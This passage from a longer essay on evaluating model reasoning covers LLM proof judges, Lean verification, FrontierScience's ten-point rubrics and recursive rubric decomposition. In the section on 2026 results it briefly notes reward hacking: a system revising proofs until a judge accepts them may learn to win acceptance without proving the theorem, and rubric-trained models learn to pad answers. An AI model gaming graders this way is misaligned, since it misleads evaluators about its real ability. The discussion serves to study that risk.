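One of their benchmarks, IMO-GradingBench, tests judges on 1,000 model-written proofs that experts have graded. The judge receives only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four categories. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The best judge, o3, was right 54.0 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3 per cent.

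Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to do much better when Luong and colleagues gave it a reference solution and specific marking guidelines. On two sets of 30 problems, its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 and 0.93. But this test was also easier, because mistakes on single proofs cancel out in an average. If the judge's error on each proof had a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors were independent, its error on an average of 30 would have a standard deviation of only $2/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.37 points. So we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the reference solution and guidelines. Lin's exam experiment is clearer evidence that judges need such help, because reliability fell sharply when he removed the official answers.

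A reference solution can also mislead a judge. Luong and colleagues report that their judge sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs. A checklist can likewise mark down answer C's unexpected argument, but in mathematics an expert can at least show that the unusual proof is valid and then fix the grade.

Graders also need a rule about how much explanation is enough. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, includes one in its instructions to the models. Models can use well-known theorems without proving them, but they have to explain every other step and say when they are unsure. The instructions also say that the judge will assume a model can't justify a step it leaves out, so the judge doesn't have to guess whether the model could have filled the gap.

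The clearest result from 2026 is encouraging because automatic grades for proofs came close to those of human experts. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system for solving contest problems and reports its results on the harder of Luong and colleagues' two proof sets. Human experts graded one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro without seeing the automatic scores. Other work had found larger discrepancies, which the paper suggests treating as a possible sign of reward hacking. A system that revises its proof until a judge accepts it may learn to get proofs accepted without proving the theorem. Two runs are too few to rule this out for other systems.

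### Letting a program check the proof

Formal verification checks the steps of an argument without a judge. The writer states the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions or results that it has already accepted. Confident wording has no effect on the outcome. Producing such a proof is difficult, however. Sheng and colleagues translated the inequality problems in their IneqMath benchmark into Lean, and the best specialised system they tested proved only 14.0 per cent of them, even with 32 attempts at each, according to the project page. This 2025 figure measures how well the systems find proofs, not how well Lean checks them.

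Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. Suppose a model answers the question about the largest $C$ with 1 and proves in Lean that $a+b \ge \sqrt{ab}$ for all positive $a$ and $b$. Lean will accept the proof because the statement is true, but the correct answer is 2. The formal statement also needs to include the claim that no larger constant works. A translation can go wrong in other ways too, such as by accidentally including contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. A person or a language model therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the question. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires understanding the question, and if the two don't match, the Lean proof doesn't show that the answer is correct.

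A verified proof may also be a poor explanation. Lean accepts both a thousand lines of routine algebra and a short argument that shows why the theorem is true.

### Points for intermediate results in science

Research problems in science rarely have a proof that a program can check, but they often have intermediate results that experts can agree on. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions from OpenAI, uses such results to grade models. Scientists wrote its research problems, which should each take at least three to five hours, and 60 of them are public. Each problem has a ten-point rubric that credits intermediate steps as well as final results, and an answer needs seven points to pass. GPT-5 grades the answers and returns the total score.

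An answer can therefore omit three points' worth of material and still pass. One problem concerns a polymer that could conduct electricity. Its rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, which correspond to the four parts of the question as follows:

| Part of the question | Points |
|---|---|
| Why chemists make the polymer in two stages, and why they use a particular catalyst | 2 |
| How the intermediate material turns into the final polymer | 3 |
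| How the polymer's structure determines its electronic properties | 4 |
| Why the method matters | 1 |

The question asks for the "complete mechanistic basis" of the conversion in the second row, but an answer could omit this and still pass if it earned full marks on everything else. An answer could also pass without the first and last rows. The electronic properties are the only part an answer must address to pass, because without them it can earn at most six points. There are 120 ways to earn exactly seven points, and the pass mark doesn't distinguish between them.

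Another rubric, about a family of dyes, gives more credit for explaining an observation than for mentioning it. An answer earns a full point for connecting the results of magnetic resonance measurements to the molecule's electronic structure, and half a point for identifying the basic pattern without a clear connection. If all ten criteria worked this way, an answer that identified every pattern without making any connections would score five and fail. To reach the pass mark of seven, it would have to make four of the ten connections, since $4 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 7$. That is stricter than the example rubric for the daughter's question, where the list (0.73) would pass and the argument (0.64) would fail if the pass mark were 70 per cent.

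Wang and colleagues require the criteria to be independent, which is hard to achieve in a derivation. In a physics problem about waves in an ionised gas, one criterion gives a point for a general formula and another for simplifying it for a cold gas. A mistake in the general formula usually carries over to the simplified version, so the model loses two points for one error. A human examiner might give credit for applying a correct method to a wrong intermediate result. GPT-5 is instructed to grade by the rubric even if the rubric seems wrong, and it doesn't see the worked solution, so a valid derivation that takes a different route can also lose points.

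The pass mark also makes the results harder to read. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 had the highest pass rate at the time, 25 per cent, but this doesn't mean that they earned a quarter of the points. If an answer has an independent chance $p$ of earning each of ten points, its chance of passing is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

which is about 25 per cent when $p$ is 0.54 and 65 per cent when $p$ is 0.7. A moderate improvement in the average answer can therefore look like a breakthrough. Wang and colleagues also discarded or changed problems on which OpenAI's own models scored highly, and they had no human experts attempt the questions for comparison.

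### Splitting criteria that are too broad

Experts wrote the reference solutions and scientific rubrics, which is expensive. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, propose a way for models to write detailed criteria by themselves. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers, and writes a first list of about seven criteria.
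2. A judge checks which sample answers meet each criterion. If more than two do, the criterion is too broad to separate good answers from better ones, and the model writes two narrower criteria.
3. Filters reject a new criterion if it overlaps with or contradicts an existing one, or if it favours a weak model's answers over a stronger model's.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, by which time there are usually about 20 criteria.
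5. A formula sets the weights and reduces those of criteria that tend to give the same verdicts.

One of their examples is a legal question about whether a court can hear evidence that a student has a reputation for dishonesty. The student falsely accused a former roommate of theft, and the roommate is now suing him for malicious prosecution. An early, vague criterion requires only that the answer "correctly considers" what the roommate has to prove. After splitting, the final list names each element the roommate has to prove, and one criterion requires the answer to explain how the student's reputation helps to prove that he acted with malice and without probable cause.

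Shen and colleagues justify the method with an upper limit on how often the total score picks the wrong answer. In the simplest case, there are $m$ equally weighted criteria, each favours the better answer by an average of $\mu$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in any two criteria has a correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

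so $m$ correlated criteria are worth only $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 7 criteria are worth 3.2 independent ones, 20 are worth 4.2, and no number of them is ever worth more than 5. Splitting a criterion therefore helps only if the new criteria add information.

The weights are proportional to $\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose three criteria have the same variance, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The correlated criteria get weights of 0.75 each, and the third gets 1. This reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it, because two nearly identical criteria together would still have about 1.4 times the weight of one independent criterion.

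JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. These are the percentages of 350 pairs that two judges ranked correctly:

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Model-written rubric, no sample answers | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Model-written rubric, with sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 |
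| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 64.8 |

The full method improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 17.7 points and Llama's by 7.4. For GPT-4o, most of the gain came from showing the rubric writer sample answers, and the adjusted weights added 3.3 points. That is less than the margin of error for either figure alone, and is consistent with the small effects in the earlier experiments on aggregation.

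Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the sample answers. In the main experiment, half came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, its accuracy with the full method fell from 73.3 to 62.3 per cent. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and Gemini was the stronger model, so its samples may have worked much like reference solutions. If so, part of the improvement comes from extra knowledge rather than better criteria.

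Splitting can also make a rubric worse. A user asked for a sales email that was as short as possible, and the first list of criteria limited it to 100 words. The final list has 30 criteria, including an analogy, a case study and statistical evidence, but no word limit. For a question about the influence of Greek thought on science, the first list penalised answers that credited the Greeks with modern ideas such as peer review. The final list rewards answers that link Greek debating methods to peer review. In both cases, the method replaced a sensible restriction with more things to mention, and models trained on rubric scores already learn to mention more.

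When Shen and colleagues used RRD as a training reward, Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, rose from 77.9 to 82.8 per cent. Training with ordinary model-written rubrics raised it to 79.2. But the benchmark also grades answers against written criteria, so the improvement may partly reflect better coverage.

### Questions without an agreed path

Questions in policy and ethics have no reference solution that rules out the alternatives, and formal validity is too easy to achieve to be much use. Anyone can turn answer A's list into a valid argument by adding the premise "If all of this is true, you should tell the doctor". Lean would accept a formal version of that argument, but the whole dispute would then be about whether the new premise is true, which Lean can't check.

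Points for intermediate results work for the parts of such a question that have known answers. A rubric for a housing policy can check the estimated cost and who would be eligible, and a rubric for the daughter's question can check what the law requires. But neither rubric can award a point for correctly weighing competing concerns, such as a father's trust against a stranger's safety, unless its author has already decided how much weight each should get.

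RRD doesn't need a reference solution, so it can produce criteria for any question. But one of its filters assumes that a stronger model's answers are better. Shen and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail where values matter, because people may prefer a more cautious or briefer answer. They recommend switching the filter off or consulting several strong models. The sample answers can also limit the criteria. If all eight tell the daughter to call the doctor immediately, the criteria may separate better and worse versions of that advice but miss the merits of answer C, which gives the father a week to speak up himself.

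Sheng and colleagues' checks for specific faults look the most promising, because a judge can recognise a bad step without knowing in advance what the best argument is. Each fault has a rough counterpart in practical advice:

| Fault in a proof | Similar fault in advice to the daughter |
|---|---|
| Generalising from a few examples | Treating one neighbour's accident as proof that drivers with early dementia are dangerous |
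| Asserting a step without support | Saying that safety has to come first without explaining why |
| Relying on a rounded value | Treating a rough guess about the risk as a precise figure |
| Making an arithmetic mistake | Misstating what the law requires |

The rule that one fault fails the whole solution shouldn't be applied unchanged to advice. It suits a proof because every step is usually necessary, whereas advice often rests on several separate reasons and can still be well supported if one of them is wrong. A grader has to work out how much of the conclusion depends on the faulty step. LMCA's raters already do this for single critiques when they multiply centrality by strength. If answer B were wrong to say that only the doctor can arrange a driving assessment, its case would be weaker, but the danger to strangers would remain. If there were no danger to strangers, its reply to the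 father's request for secrecy would no longer hold.

The closest substitute for validity is therefore how much confidence in the conclusion should remain after the best criticism of the reasons. The standard would have to be expert agreement. LMCA's raters came close to agreeing on individual critiques, but there were few raters and they may have shared a philosophical outlook. Grading a policy argument would also require raters who know the facts and don't all share the same politics.

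Unsupported steps would be the hardest fault to judge. Mathematicians can cite a well-known theorem without proving it, but ethics has no agreed list of premises that an answer may take for granted. As a partial check, a judge could read the reasons with the recommendation removed and say which recommendation they support. Answer A's eight points fit telling the doctor and staying silent equally well, so the judge would have to guess. Answer B's reasons clearly support telling her. The test needs no reference solution, and answer C's different argument would also pass, but it doesn't show whether the reasons are true or strong enough.
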